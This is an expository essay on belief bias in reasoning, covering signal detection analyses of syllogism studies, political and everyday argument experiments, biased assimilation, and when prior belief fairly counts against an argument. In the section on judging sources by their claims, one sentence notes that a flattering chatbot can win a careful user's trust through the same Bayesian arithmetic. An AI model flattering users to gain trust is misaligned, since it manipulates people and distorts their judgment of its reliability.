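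The measure d' requires the spread for valid arguments to equal the spread for invalid ones. The estimated ratio of valid to invalid spread was 1.06 when conclusions were believable and 1.09 when they were not, and both estimates were compatible with 1. When the team deliberately pooled the answers within each study, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and seemed clearly different from 1. Pooling therefore probably explains why Dube and colleagues had rejected d'. The equal-spread assumption did fail in one study of easy syllogisms, where people got nearly everything right.

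A new experiment with 125 people backed this up without using confidence ratings. Participants saw two, three or four abstract syllogisms and had to pick either the only valid one or the only invalid one. If the spreads are equal, people should be equally good at both tasks, and they nearly were. With two syllogisms, they picked the valid one 64 percent of the time and the invalid one 60 percent of the time.

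On the second question, average d_a was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. The statistical test favored no difference over some difference, but each estimate could be off by about 0.16, so a small effect remains possible. The evidence is also narrower than the sample of 993 people suggests, because two research groups ran 21 of the 22 studies and nearly all the studies used the same 16 forms of syllogism.

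An average of no effect can also hide an effect in some people. One of the studies had scores for 182 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. One puzzle asks how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days (the answer is 100, not 5). The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a d' of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. The other 71 had 0.55 and 0.49, a difference too small to be reliable. Believability does not by itself change discrimination, but more reflective people seem to discriminate better when they doubt the conclusion. The font experiment showed a similar pattern among students who scored well on abstract reasoning.

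### Reading a d' and a c

A reader's d' measures how closely their answers follow a distinction that the researcher built into the arguments, but not how they reached those answers. Someone who notices that the flawed arguments tend to use certain words can score well without following the logic. A low d' can come from careful thought about a different question, such as whether the premises are true. The same reader will also score lower if the flaws are subtler, so two studies may report different values even if their readers are equally skilled.

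A single value of c measures how readily a reader accepts arguments in general. Measuring belief bias takes two values, one for conclusions the reader accepts and one for conclusions the reader rejects. The difference between them doesn't show whether the reader applied a different standard or the arguments seemed stronger. A reader who has good reason to think that most of the arguments in a set are valid will make fewer errors by accepting them readily, so a low standard is not a mistake in itself.

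Both measures also require many judgments. Even when a reader judges 16 valid and 16 invalid arguments, the estimates are rough. If the reader's true d' is 1, the estimated d' will typically be off by almost half a unit. The measures are therefore much more reliable for comparing groups than for ranking individuals.

Response bias can affect how many bad arguments people accept for each side, even when their discrimination is equal for welcome and unwelcome conclusions. The readers in the invented example have the same d' for both, but they accept 69 percent of the invalid arguments for welcome conclusions and 31 percent of those for unwelcome ones. If they come to rely on the arguments they accept, they will rely on more than twice as many bad ones for the views they already hold.

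## Political and everyday arguments: prior belief against argument quality

Readers of political arguments, unlike participants in most syllogism experiments, don't agree on which conclusions are believable. "Tax increases harm the economy" seems obvious to some readers and wrong to others, so belief bias should make them disagree about whether the same argument is valid.

### Political syllogisms

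Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, tested this on 924 visitors to YourMorals.org, where volunteers fill in psychological surveys. The visitors rated themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and then judged 16 short arguments, half of them valid. Half of the conclusions were views that liberals tend to hold, such as "abortion is not murder", and half were views that conservatives tend to hold. The instructions told people to assume that the premises were true and to answer yes if and only if the conclusion could be derived from them. One item ran: all dangerous drugs should be illegal, marijuana is a dangerous drug, therefore marijuana should be illegal. The conclusion follows, so the correct answer is yes, even for someone who wants marijuana legalized.

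People got 73 percent of the answers right, but their politics also affected their judgments. With each step toward the conservative end of the scale, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to accept an argument with a conservative conclusion and about 4 points less likely to accept one with a liberal conclusion. For each kind of argument, the difference between the two ends of the scale was roughly 24 points.

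As a result, liberals were better at spotting flawed arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives were better at spotting flawed arguments for liberal ones. Politics shifted acceptance by the same amount for valid and invalid arguments, so this pattern does not reflect sharper reasoning about views people dislike. Gampa and colleagues measured the shift in odds, a scale that, like z, stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, so the result is not an artifact of comparing raw percentage gaps. In signal detection terms, politics changed the criterion for accepting an argument but left people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones about the same.

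A second study tested whether the bias would persist after a short training session in logic. In the training, 1,489 visitors to another research website, Project Implicit, judged four easy arguments and learned the right answer after each. They then judged four test arguments in more natural language. In one, a judge thinks that people may end the life of any living thing that isn't a person, and that fetuses are persons. She concludes that nobody may end a fetus's life. This is invalid, because her first belief does not rule out ending a person's life. People still rated arguments as more logical when the conclusion suited their politics.

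They also got only 53 percent right, barely better than guessing. People had poor accuracy and a political slant even after a few minutes of training, but this doesn't show that training was useless, since everyone in this study had it and the arguments were new. A third study gave the same four arguments to a nationally representative sample of 1,109 Americans, excluding moderates. They scored 56 percent, and the slant was about half as large as in the second study. Gampa and colleagues describe the effects across the three studies as modest.

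### Paying people to get it right

People in these experiments may know the right answer but give the one that favors their party, which survey researchers call partisan cheerleading. For example, supporters of the governing party often rate the economy more highly than supporters of the opposition do, and paying respondents for correct answers narrows the gap.

In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023) ran four studies testing whether payment affects how people judge syllogisms. They improved on the earlier design by asking about ideology in a separate session, a week earlier in the first study, so that participants were less likely to connect it with the logic task. They also linked the terms of each argument with an invented word. In one argument, all abortions are mibs and all mibs are a personal choice, so every abortion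 is a personal choice. Because "mibs" is an invented word, participants can't reject the argument on the grounds that they know a premise is false.

The first study, with 141 Americans and no bonus, found the usual pattern. The second found the same pattern among 192 people who could earn 4 cents for each correct answer. Only the third study directly compared people with and without a bonus. It offered a random half of its 439 participants 10 cents per correct answer, enough to nearly double their pay. Those offered the bonus got 16.3 of the 24 syllogisms right and the others 15.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The influence of ideology was no smaller in the bonus group.

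The table gives the share of political arguments that people at the two ends of the scale accepted as valid in the third study.

| Participants | Valid, own side | Invalid, own side | Valid, other side | Invalid, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal (43 people) | 87% | 60% | 74% | 48% |
| Very conservative (39 people) | 91% | 60% | 74% | 41% |

These rates give a d' of about 0.9 for their own side's arguments and 0.7 for the other side's among the very liberal, and 1.1 and 0.9 among the very conservative. The criterion for accepting an argument, c, is lower for their own side by 0.4 of a standard deviation among the very liberal and 0.6 among the very conservative. These estimates are rough because each person judged only three arguments of each kind and the rates pool everyone's answers, but they are consistent in direction with the odds in Gampa and colleagues' first study.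 People discriminated among their own side's arguments no worse than among the other side's, but they accepted more arguments from their own side.

The ten-cent bonus may not have made people think harder. It did not improve answers on the neutral syllogisms either, and it did not reduce the number of people who gave the same answer to all 24 questions. The result therefore doesn't show that people were trying their best and could not help being biased. It does count against the cheerleading explanation, because someone who knows the right answer needs no extra thought to give it.

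In the fourth study, 95 German students, most of them environmentalists, judged arguments about the environment in a laboratory, with a bonus for everyone. They correctly rejected 65 percent of the invalid arguments for anti-environmentalist conclusions but only 48 percent of the invalid arguments for pro-environmentalist ones. Keller and colleagues also describe similar results from other teams, including one that studied a representative sample of Swedes. In an American project, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection judged syllogisms better overall but were just as biased toward their own side as people who scored lower.

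All of these studies use ideology to predict judgments, but ideology is only a stand-in for prior agreement. Many conservatives, for example, would legalize marijuana. When Keller and colleagues also asked people about individual issues, their positions correlated with their general ideology at between 0.50 and 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreeing with a particular conclusion therefore probably influences judgments more than the ideology results suggest.

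### Arguments of the kind people read online

Syllogisms have the advantage of a right answer, but they are unlike most of what people read. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, report three experiments that used short political arguments in ordinary prose. Participants first rated eight claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", from extremely false to extremely true. They then read one argument on each topic and rated its quality on a six-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good.

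None of these arguments is logically valid, so the researchers had to define a good argument another way. According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news report on the experiments, the good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for example that the gun homicide rate in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 comparable rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim in other words or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people compared the two kinds side by side to confirm that the good ones looked better.

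In the first experiment, people rated the good arguments higher, but the difference between arguments they agreed with and those they disagreed with was roughly three times as large. The second experiment tested whether asking for opinions first had prompted people to use them in their ratings. Half the participants rated the arguments before giving their opinions, and this made no noticeable difference.

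The third experiment replaced the varied bad arguments with ones that either appealed to authority or were inconsistent, with evidence on both sides. One inconsistent argument about abortion starts with the claims that abortions are safe and that women who are denied one tend to have worse health and finances later. It then moves to the objection that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, returns to women's bodily autonomy, and concludes that abortion should be legal. People rated the inconsistent arguments below the good ones but above the appeals to authority.

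For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used nearly the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Participants on both the left and the right gave the higher rating to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. In most comparisons of pro and con arguments, one side's evidence may have been better, but here the evidence was practically identical.

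The ratings may not be a plain mistake. Someone who cares more about bodily autonomy than about the status of the fetus may find that the same mix of considerations, taken together, favors legal abortion and so supports that conclusion better than the opposite one. Whether that makes the ratings reasonable depends on what role prior belief should have in judging an argument's strength.

### What "three times" compares

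The belief effect in these experiments is the difference in ratings between people at the top and bottom of the belief scale. The quality effect is the difference in ratings between the good arguments and whichever bad ones the researchers wrote. The ratio of the two therefore depends a lot on how bad the bad arguments are.

Two related experiments examined how prior belief and argument quality affect people's evaluations of arguments. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) gave 152 Americans good, inconsistent and authority-based arguments, each exactly 75 words long. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025) used only good and inconsistent arguments, with 112 Americans. Both experiments used the same six-point scale.

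| Experiment | Full range of belief | Good against flawed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, flaw is an appeal to authority | 1.95 points | 1.45 points | 1.3 |
| 2024, flaw is inconsistency | 1.95 points | 0.79 points | 2.5 |
| 2025, flaw is inconsistency | 1.2 points | 0.68 points | 1.8 |

Within a single experiment, the ratio between the effect of prior agreement and the effect of a flaw nearly doubles from one flaw to the other. In the 2025 experiment, the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects might be about the same size. The safest reading is that, over the full range of opinion, prior agreement matters at least as much as the flaws these researchers chose.

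In the 2025 experiment, each step toward agreement on the seven-point belief scale was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher. Two readers would have to be between three and four steps apart, roughly the distance from "extremely true" to the middle of the scale or just below it, before the one who agreed rated an inconsistent argument as highly as the other rated a good one. Most pairs of readers are not at opposite extremes, but on a topic like abortion many are that far apart.

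Deans-Browne and colleagues describe a 1997 test in which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used one-sentence arguments and measured their quality by the ratings of eight philosophers. In that test, too, people's own beliefs predicted their ratings better than the quality of the argument did.

### Does agreement dull the eye for quality?

In both experiments in the table, readers who strongly agreed with a conclusion rated both good and flawed arguments for it higher than readers who disagreed did, but the two groups marked the flawed arguments down by about as much. The effects of prior agreement and argument quality therefore seemed to be additive.

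Whether prior belief affects how well people tell good arguments from bad ones depends on how one analyzes the ratings. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference abstract, Deans-Browne and Singmann analyzed ratings of good and bad arguments in two ways. When they treated the six-point scale as an ordinary number, they found no interaction between belief and quality. When they sorted the ratings into favorable and unfavorable and applied signal detection theory, they found that people discriminated better between good and bad arguments the more strongly they held their beliefs about them. They had not expected an interaction in this direction. In syllogism experiments, discrimination had if anything been worse for believable conclusions.

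The ordinary analysis assumes that the step from 1 to 2 on the scale equals the step from 3 to 4, while the signal detection analysis assumes that impressions follow a bell curve and ignores the difference between a 4 and a 6. Deans-Browne and Singmann thought the conflict came from assumptions like these and left open which method was better. It is well established that agreement raises ratings of prose arguments, but unsettled whether it changes how well people tell good arguments from bad.

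The main aim of the 2025 experiment was to find out why agreement raises ratings. The hypothesis was that an argument readers agree with brings related knowledge to mind, which they then count as extra support. If so, readers should later confuse what the argument said with what they already knew, and be more likely to say they recognize any statement that fits their beliefs, whether or not they had read it. To test this, participants took a surprise memory test after the ratings, with ten statements for each argument, some from the argument and some new.

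Readers were mostly no more likely to have false memories of statements they found congenial. For the inconsistent arguments, they were slightly more confident about the most congenial statements than the least congenial, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. The good arguments showed no such difference. This effect is too small to explain the difference in ratings. The researchers suspect that readers sometimes update sensibly on what they know and sometimes, when an argument is hard to follow, answer the easier question of whether they believe it.

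### Evidence about the death penalty

The best-known experiment on opinion and evidence is in Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, in which people read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. As Guess and Coppock (2020) describe it, the researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, 24 for capital punishment and 24 against. For each study, the students read the result, then a description of the method with criticisms and replies, and rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was. One study compared murder rates in the same states over time, and the other compared neighboring states with and without capital punishment. Some students saw the first method support deterrence and the second oppose it, and others saw the reverse.

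The ratings ran from −8 to 8. These are the averages.

| Rating | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each group preferred the study that supported its view. The opponents were not impressed by either study, and showed their preference mainly by judging the one that contradicted them harshly. Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation.

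After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment reported becoming more favorable to it by 1.5 points, and opponents reported becoming less favorable by 1.7. Reading the same balanced evidence had apparently moved the two groups further apart.

Later studies have supported the two claims to very different degrees. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people online in 2014 and got similar ratings. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better done by 3.2 points, compared with 3.1 in the original, and opponents rated the other study as better done by 2.8 points, compared with 1.8. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, using essays on two controversial issues.

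Lord and colleagues measured polarization by asking students how much their views had changed, which people may not report accurately. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after people saw the evidence had found polarization. In one of those replications, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that genuine polarization is infrequent but does happen when people look at mixed evidence.

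Guess and Coppock mainly object that the original study had no control group. Every student read the same mixture of evidence, so the study could not show what effect the evidence had. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they saw. So a person can rate a study poorly and still learn from it, and a low rating doesn't prove that an argument had no effect on its reader.

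### Motivated skepticism

Readers could favor arguments they agree with by judging them leniently, judging opposing arguments harshly, or both. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought the arguments in earlier experiments were too dull to provoke people, so they ran similar experiments with real political material from organizations such as the National Rifle Association and the NAACP, the civil rights group.

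Two studies tested 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. Each student read four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action and rated their strength from 0 to 100. To encourage fairness, the researchers told students to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

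Students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. The balance of ratings differed between the most opposed and the most favorable students by 33 to 47 percent of its possible range, depending on the study and the issue. Students also spent a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, and several seconds longer if they knew a lot about politics or felt strongly. In the second study, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about those they agreed with, and almost all of the thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with were attacks.

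In another task, students saw 16 hidden arguments, each labeled only with the group it came from, and could open eight. The students who knew most about politics picked 70 to 75 percent from groups on their own side, despite instructions to be even-handed. Experiments that give everyone the same arguments don't capture this bias, because it affects which arguments people read before they rate any.

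Political knowledge made the bias in ratings worse. Among the best-informed third, attitudes shifted the ratings by between 48 and 67 percent of the range, while the least-informed third showed a reliable effect in only one of four comparisons. Each group had only about 20 people, and less informed students may not always have recognized which side an argument supported. Taber and Lodge attribute the stronger bias to well-informed people having more material for counterarguments. This is compatible with the finding that more reflective people are better at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones, because knowing many facts about gun control is different from being good at logic, and people may use those facts mostly to find fault.

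*Reasoning about climate change* compared quick reactions to climate arguments with considered ones and found no distinctive support for the theory that people deliberate in order to defend their side. Deliberation did seem to bring people's judgments of arguments against climate action or climate science closer to their prior beliefs. It had no detectable effect on judgments of arguments for climate action or climate science, possibly because those arguments were so familiar that people had already made up their minds about them.

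Taber and Lodge also reported polarization, which they measured by comparing students' attitudes before and after reading a balanced set of arguments. The best-informed students, and those who had rated the arguments most unevenly, became more extreme. But no group answered the attitude questions twice without reading arguments in between, so Guess and Coppock's objection about controls applies here too. The evidence for biased ratings is much stronger than the evidence for polarization.

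### Is the bias equal on the left and the right?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis of experiments led by Peter Ditto, one of Gampa's co-authors, concluded that American liberals and conservatives show similar levels of partisan bias. Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in 2019 that this was a false equivalence. They argued that researchers had chosen the issues and materials in these experiments for other purposes, often in ways that would hide a difference between the two sides. They also argued that it makes little sense to call a judgment biased without a standard of accuracy. If conservatives and liberals each trust evidence that fits what they know, a difference in their ratings doesn't show that either side is irrational.

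Using syllogisms partly addresses the second complaint, because validity is a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on politics. Gampa et al. and Keller et al. found the bias in both liberals and conservatives, and Keller et al. describe it as symmetrical. Neither team found that liberals and conservatives differed in judging arguments without political content.

The complaint about materials is harder to answer. Ditto and colleagues themselves held that a fair comparison requires liberals and conservatives to evaluate the same information with only its partisan direction changed. Gampa and colleagues doubted that their own arguments passed this test. In their national sample, liberals agreed with the liberal conclusions only 0.39 points more than with the conservative ones on average, while conservatives favored the conservative conclusions by 1.48 points. Because conservatives had a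 much stronger preference between the conclusions, any greater bias among them might have come from the choice of arguments rather than from the people. Gampa and colleagues therefore concluded that the bias exists on both sides and declined to say which side has more.

The results of Keller and colleagues' third study have the same limits. The bar moved further for the very conservative than for the very liberal, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference means little, and a different choice of issues could easily reverse it. The reversed texts in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment allow a fairer comparison because both sides read nearly the same sentences. Even so, a conclusion about abortion or gun control may matter more to one side than its opposite does to the other.

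## When prior belief is a fair reason to doubt an argument

Jonathan Baron and John Jost argued that it makes little sense to call a judgment biased without a standard of accuracy, and their point applies well beyond comparisons of the political left and right. A reader who marks an argument down because its conclusion seems false may be reasoning well or making a mistake, depending mainly on what the reader is judging.

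### Validity and soundness

Judging an argument's validity by whether one believes its conclusion is always a mistake. A reader who knows that the premises are true and the conclusion is false can call the argument invalid without tracing its logic, because a valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. But disbelieving the conclusion is not enough without also knowing that the premises are true. No similar shortcut shows that an argument is valid, since many invalid arguments have true conclusions.

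A sound argument must also have true premises, and here the conclusion often can count. The conclusion of a valid argument is true in every situation where all the premises are true, so it is at least as probable as the premises taken together:

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(the conclusion is true)

To be consistent, a reader who gives the conclusion of a valid argument a 5 percent probability must give the premises together at most 5 percent. Philosophers often say that one person's *modus ponens* is another's *modus tollens*, meaning that one reader accepts the premises and therefore the conclusion, while another rejects the conclusion and therefore at least one premise.

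A meat-eater might give a probability of 5 percent to the conclusion of the argument about meat, with its third premise added (that it is wrong to eat wrongly produced food). She must then think it at least 95 percent likely that some premise is false, so her doubts about the separate premises must add up to at least 95 points. She is nearly certain about the farms (1 point of doubt) and fairly sure that causing the pain is wrong (5 points). That leaves at least 89 points of doubt for the third premise, so she can give it a probability of at most 11 percent.

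She may accept that. Or she may remember that she refuses to buy chocolate made with forced labor, for much the same reason the third premise gives, and decide that 11 percent is far too low. In that case, 5 percent was also too low for the conclusion. The inequality rules out certain combinations of beliefs, but it doesn't determine which belief she should revise.

Long arguments leave more room for doubt. Ten unrelated premises that each have a 90 percent chance of being true have only about a 35 percent chance of all being true. So a reader can think that every step of a long argument is likely but that its conclusion is unlikely, without being able to say which step is wrong.

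### Repugnant conclusions and reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers openly reject premises because they find the conclusion unbelievable. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known example. It argues from plausible-looking premises to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Many philosophers take this as proof that one of the premises is false, though they have disagreed for decades about which, and a few accept the conclusion.

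The method behind such moves is reflective equilibrium, a name that John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about particular cases and general principles that seem to explain them. When the two conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit. Neither has automatic priority, so a firm judgment that some act is permissible is evidence against a principle that forbids it. Someone who gave prior agreement no weight would be misapplying the method.

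Rawls counted only considered judgments, though, and left out those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The meat-eater's 5 percent is doubtful for the last reason. Peter Singer, who has argued for vegetarianism since the 1970s, goes further and holds that many common moral intuitions are leftovers of evolution and culture that deserve little weight against a well-supported principle. So philosophers agree that the inequality holds but disagree about how far a moral reaction to the conclusion should count against the premises. There is no accepted figure for how much prior agreement *ought* to affect a reader's rating of a moral argument.

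### Judging the source by the claim

Many arguments rest on someone's report, and whether to believe a report can depend on what it claims. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) gives the example of a friend near Berkeley who says she saw a coyote. The listener believes her, but if she said she saw a polar bear, the listener would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. The evidence in both cases is the friend's word, but only the coyote sighting fits what the listener already knows.

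A small model shows that this can be reasonable. A source is either always right or guesses at random, and readers think the two equally likely. The source asserts a claim to which a reader gave probability b. A source that is always right makes the assertion only if the claim is true, which by the reader's own lights has probability b. A guesser makes it half the time. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

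b / (b + ½)

| Belief in the claim beforehand | Source is reliable, after the assertion | Claim is true, after the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 17% | 25% |

The reader at 90 percent and the reader at 10 percent heard the same words from the same source, and one now trusts it nearly four times as much as the other, though neither has made an error. A flattering chatbot can win a careful user's trust by the same arithmetic. The last column shows that every reader also moves toward the claim, because the assertion is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader at 10 percent moves up by 15 points while trusting the source less than before. Guess and Coppock found something similar in their capital punishment experiments, where people disparaged a study and still learned from it.

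Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, develop a more general version, in which the reliability of a source limits how far its evidence can change anyone's belief. If a source has a 60 percent chance of being reliable, belief levels off short of certainty no matter how strong the evidence it reports. In one experiment testing whether ordinary judgments follow this pattern, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the number of experiments and the source made a large difference, and fifty experiments in *Science* scored higher than the two effects added together would produce, as the model predicts.

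Critical thinking textbooks have often treated appeals to the source as fallacies, on the principle that arguments should be judged on their content alone. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes a growing literature that rejects this principle for a broad range of cases.

### Scientists judging evidence

Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) tested how much people who evaluate evidence for a living are swayed by its result. In the first of two studies described in MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them research of low or high quality. They gave higher ratings to research that fitted their new beliefs, especially if the beliefs were strong. Nobody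 had a stake in the made-up issues, which suggests that the effect can occur without a wish to defend anything.

The second study used real experts. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler mailed descriptions of a hypothetical but typical telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, of whom 38 and 30 percent replied. The descriptions varied in the quality of the methods, such as how the experimenters randomized and whether they used blind judges, and in whether the result was positive or negative. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result matched their own view. The skeptics did so somewhat more, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

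The skeptics were not necessarily the more biased group, because in the model above a firmer opinion is enough to make people's judgments of a source depend more on what it reports. For example, with invented numbers, suppose skeptics give telepathy a 1 percent chance of being real and parapsychologists give it 80 percent. Skeptics should then think a source 2 percent likely to be reliable if it reports telepathy and 66 percent likely if it reports none. For parapsychologists, the figures should be 62 and 29 percent. The gap is about twice as large for the skeptics.

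This defense has a limit, because Koehler's scientists could read how the experiment was done. A surprising result is a reason to suspect faults that the description leaves out, but not to think worse of a randomization procedure that the description includes. In an earlier experiment that MacCoun also describes, Michael Mahoney sent behavior modification experts versions of one manuscript with identical methods and different results. The experts rated the methods higher when the results supported their views. The manuscript also contained an accidental typographical error of some technical relevance, and reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it. Checking an unexpected result more carefully is a sensible use of time, but a reviewer who does so should remember that papers with welcome results would probably have shown faults too under the same scrutiny.

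MacCoun adds a separate defense for when people must decide yes or no. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, a person should accept the claim only when they are at least 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, confident that it is true. They can demand less confidence when rejecting a true claim would be the worse mistake. This justifies different thresholds for different conclusions, but not different opinions of how strongly the evidence supports them.

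### Strength needs knowledge of the world

Judging an argument's strength takes background knowledge even when nobody doubts the source. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) examines three supposed fallacies that textbooks usually condemn for their form: the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same form as "this drug is safe, because fifty trials found no side effects", but the second is a decent argument. If the drug were harmful, fifty trials would probably have shown it. If there were no ghosts, nobody would have proved it either. Baccini and Hartmann's ratio x, the probability of the premises if the conclusion is false divided by their probability if it is true, is therefore small for the drug and close to 1 for the ghosts. Hahn and Oaksford proposed a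 theory of argument strength based on such probabilities, and people's judgments in experiments with the three fallacies largely followed it.

Prior belief is a fair reason to doubt an argument in some cases but not others. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, notes that how far an argument should change a belief depends on where the belief started, but that some measures of argument strength don't depend on the starting point. The likelihood ratio x is one such measure. It depends on what the reader knows about how the premises would come to be true, not on the reader's prior probability for the conclusion. Two people who know the same things about drug trials should therefore agree on how strong the argument is, even if one began 5 percent sure of its conclusion and the other 95 percent. A reader who rates the argument as weaker just because the drug seems dangerous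 has confused the argument's strength with the probability of its conclusion.

People who disagree about a conclusion seldom know the same things. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is ahead. One believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes that Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Jern and colleagues prove that reasonable people cannot move in opposite directions if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and they agree on how it does. The evidence must also depend on some other factor about which they hold different beliefs. In the capital punishment experiment of Lord and colleagues, one such factor could be the researchers' expectations. Students who thought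 that most experts disagreed with them, and that researchers tend to find what they expect, had grounds to discount the study that contradicted their view.

In moral arguments the further factor is often a value, such as bodily autonomy, to which readers of Deans-Browne and Singmann's reversed abortion texts may have given weight. But ranking autonomy above the status of the fetus comes close to accepting the conclusion already. Moral background beliefs are much harder to separate from moral conclusions than background knowledge about clinical trials is from an opinion about one drug, which is easy, and I doubt that any rating scale separates them.

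### Why a partisan gap is not proof of motivated reasoning

Partisans rate the same material differently, and researchers have often attributed this to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning driven by the wish for a particular conclusion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two usual experiments cannot establish this cause. In one, used by Lord and colleagues, readers see identical methods described as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome result. Changing the result changes whether readers like it, but also whether it fits their other beliefs. In the other, readers see identical information attributed to their own party or the opposing one. Changing the party also changes whether the source seems trustworthy. A reader who wanted only the truth could give a different rating for either reason.

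Better designs control for these other factors. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people for the median of their beliefs about a political fact, meaning the figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them the truth was higher or lower than that figure, and they judged whether the source was truthful. By their own estimate, either message had a 50 percent chance of being correct, so it should not have changed their opinion of the source, as in the middle row of the table. People still trusted politically welcome messages more, on topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

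Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people received information, which shouldn't affect a rational person's final view. Participants read reasons for or against real ballot propositions and learned which party's supporters backed them, either before or after reading the reasons. They rated reasons that matched their prior views as more persuasive, as people usually do. But the endorsements had no more influence when they came first, so there was no sign that they had biased how participants read the reasons. In a second study, participants were assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those assigned to argue against it,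 compared with nearly 12 percent when they knew their side from the start.

People do engage in motivated reasoning about politics, but the size of an ordinary partisan gap is a poor measure of it. They seem to do it more reliably when they are arguing for a side than when they simply belong to one.

### Three objections

The first objection is that readers may count their prior belief twice. Imagine two sources of the kind in the model, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Their reports are equally strong and cancel out, so no reader's belief should change. Now suppose a reader who is 90 percent sure of the claim uses that belief to rate the sources' reliability, at 64 percent for the one that agrees and 17 percent for the one that disagrees, and then weighs the reports by those ratings. A report from a source with reliability r is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times as likely if it is true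 as if it is false. The welcome report now counts 4.6 to 1 for the claim and the unwelcome one only 1.4 to 1 against, and the reader ends at 97 percent. A reader who starts at 10 percent ends at 3, so balanced evidence has pushed the two further apart. Lord and colleagues made the same criticism of their students. They largely excused the students' skepticism of the unwelcome study, but faulted them for then using the evidence to strengthen the belief that had made them skeptical.

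Another objection is that the prior may be a bad one. Hahn acknowledges that probability theory, like logic, can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent but not that it is true. A slaveholder in 1800 who assigned a 5 percent probability to the claim that slavery is wrong could have dismissed every valid argument for that claim and satisfied the inequality each time. MacCoun calls the prior "an open door to personal bias". Reflective equilibrium reduces this risk a little because it requires people to examine where their judgments came from, but someone whose considered judgments are all distorted in the same way can still reach an equilibrium among them.

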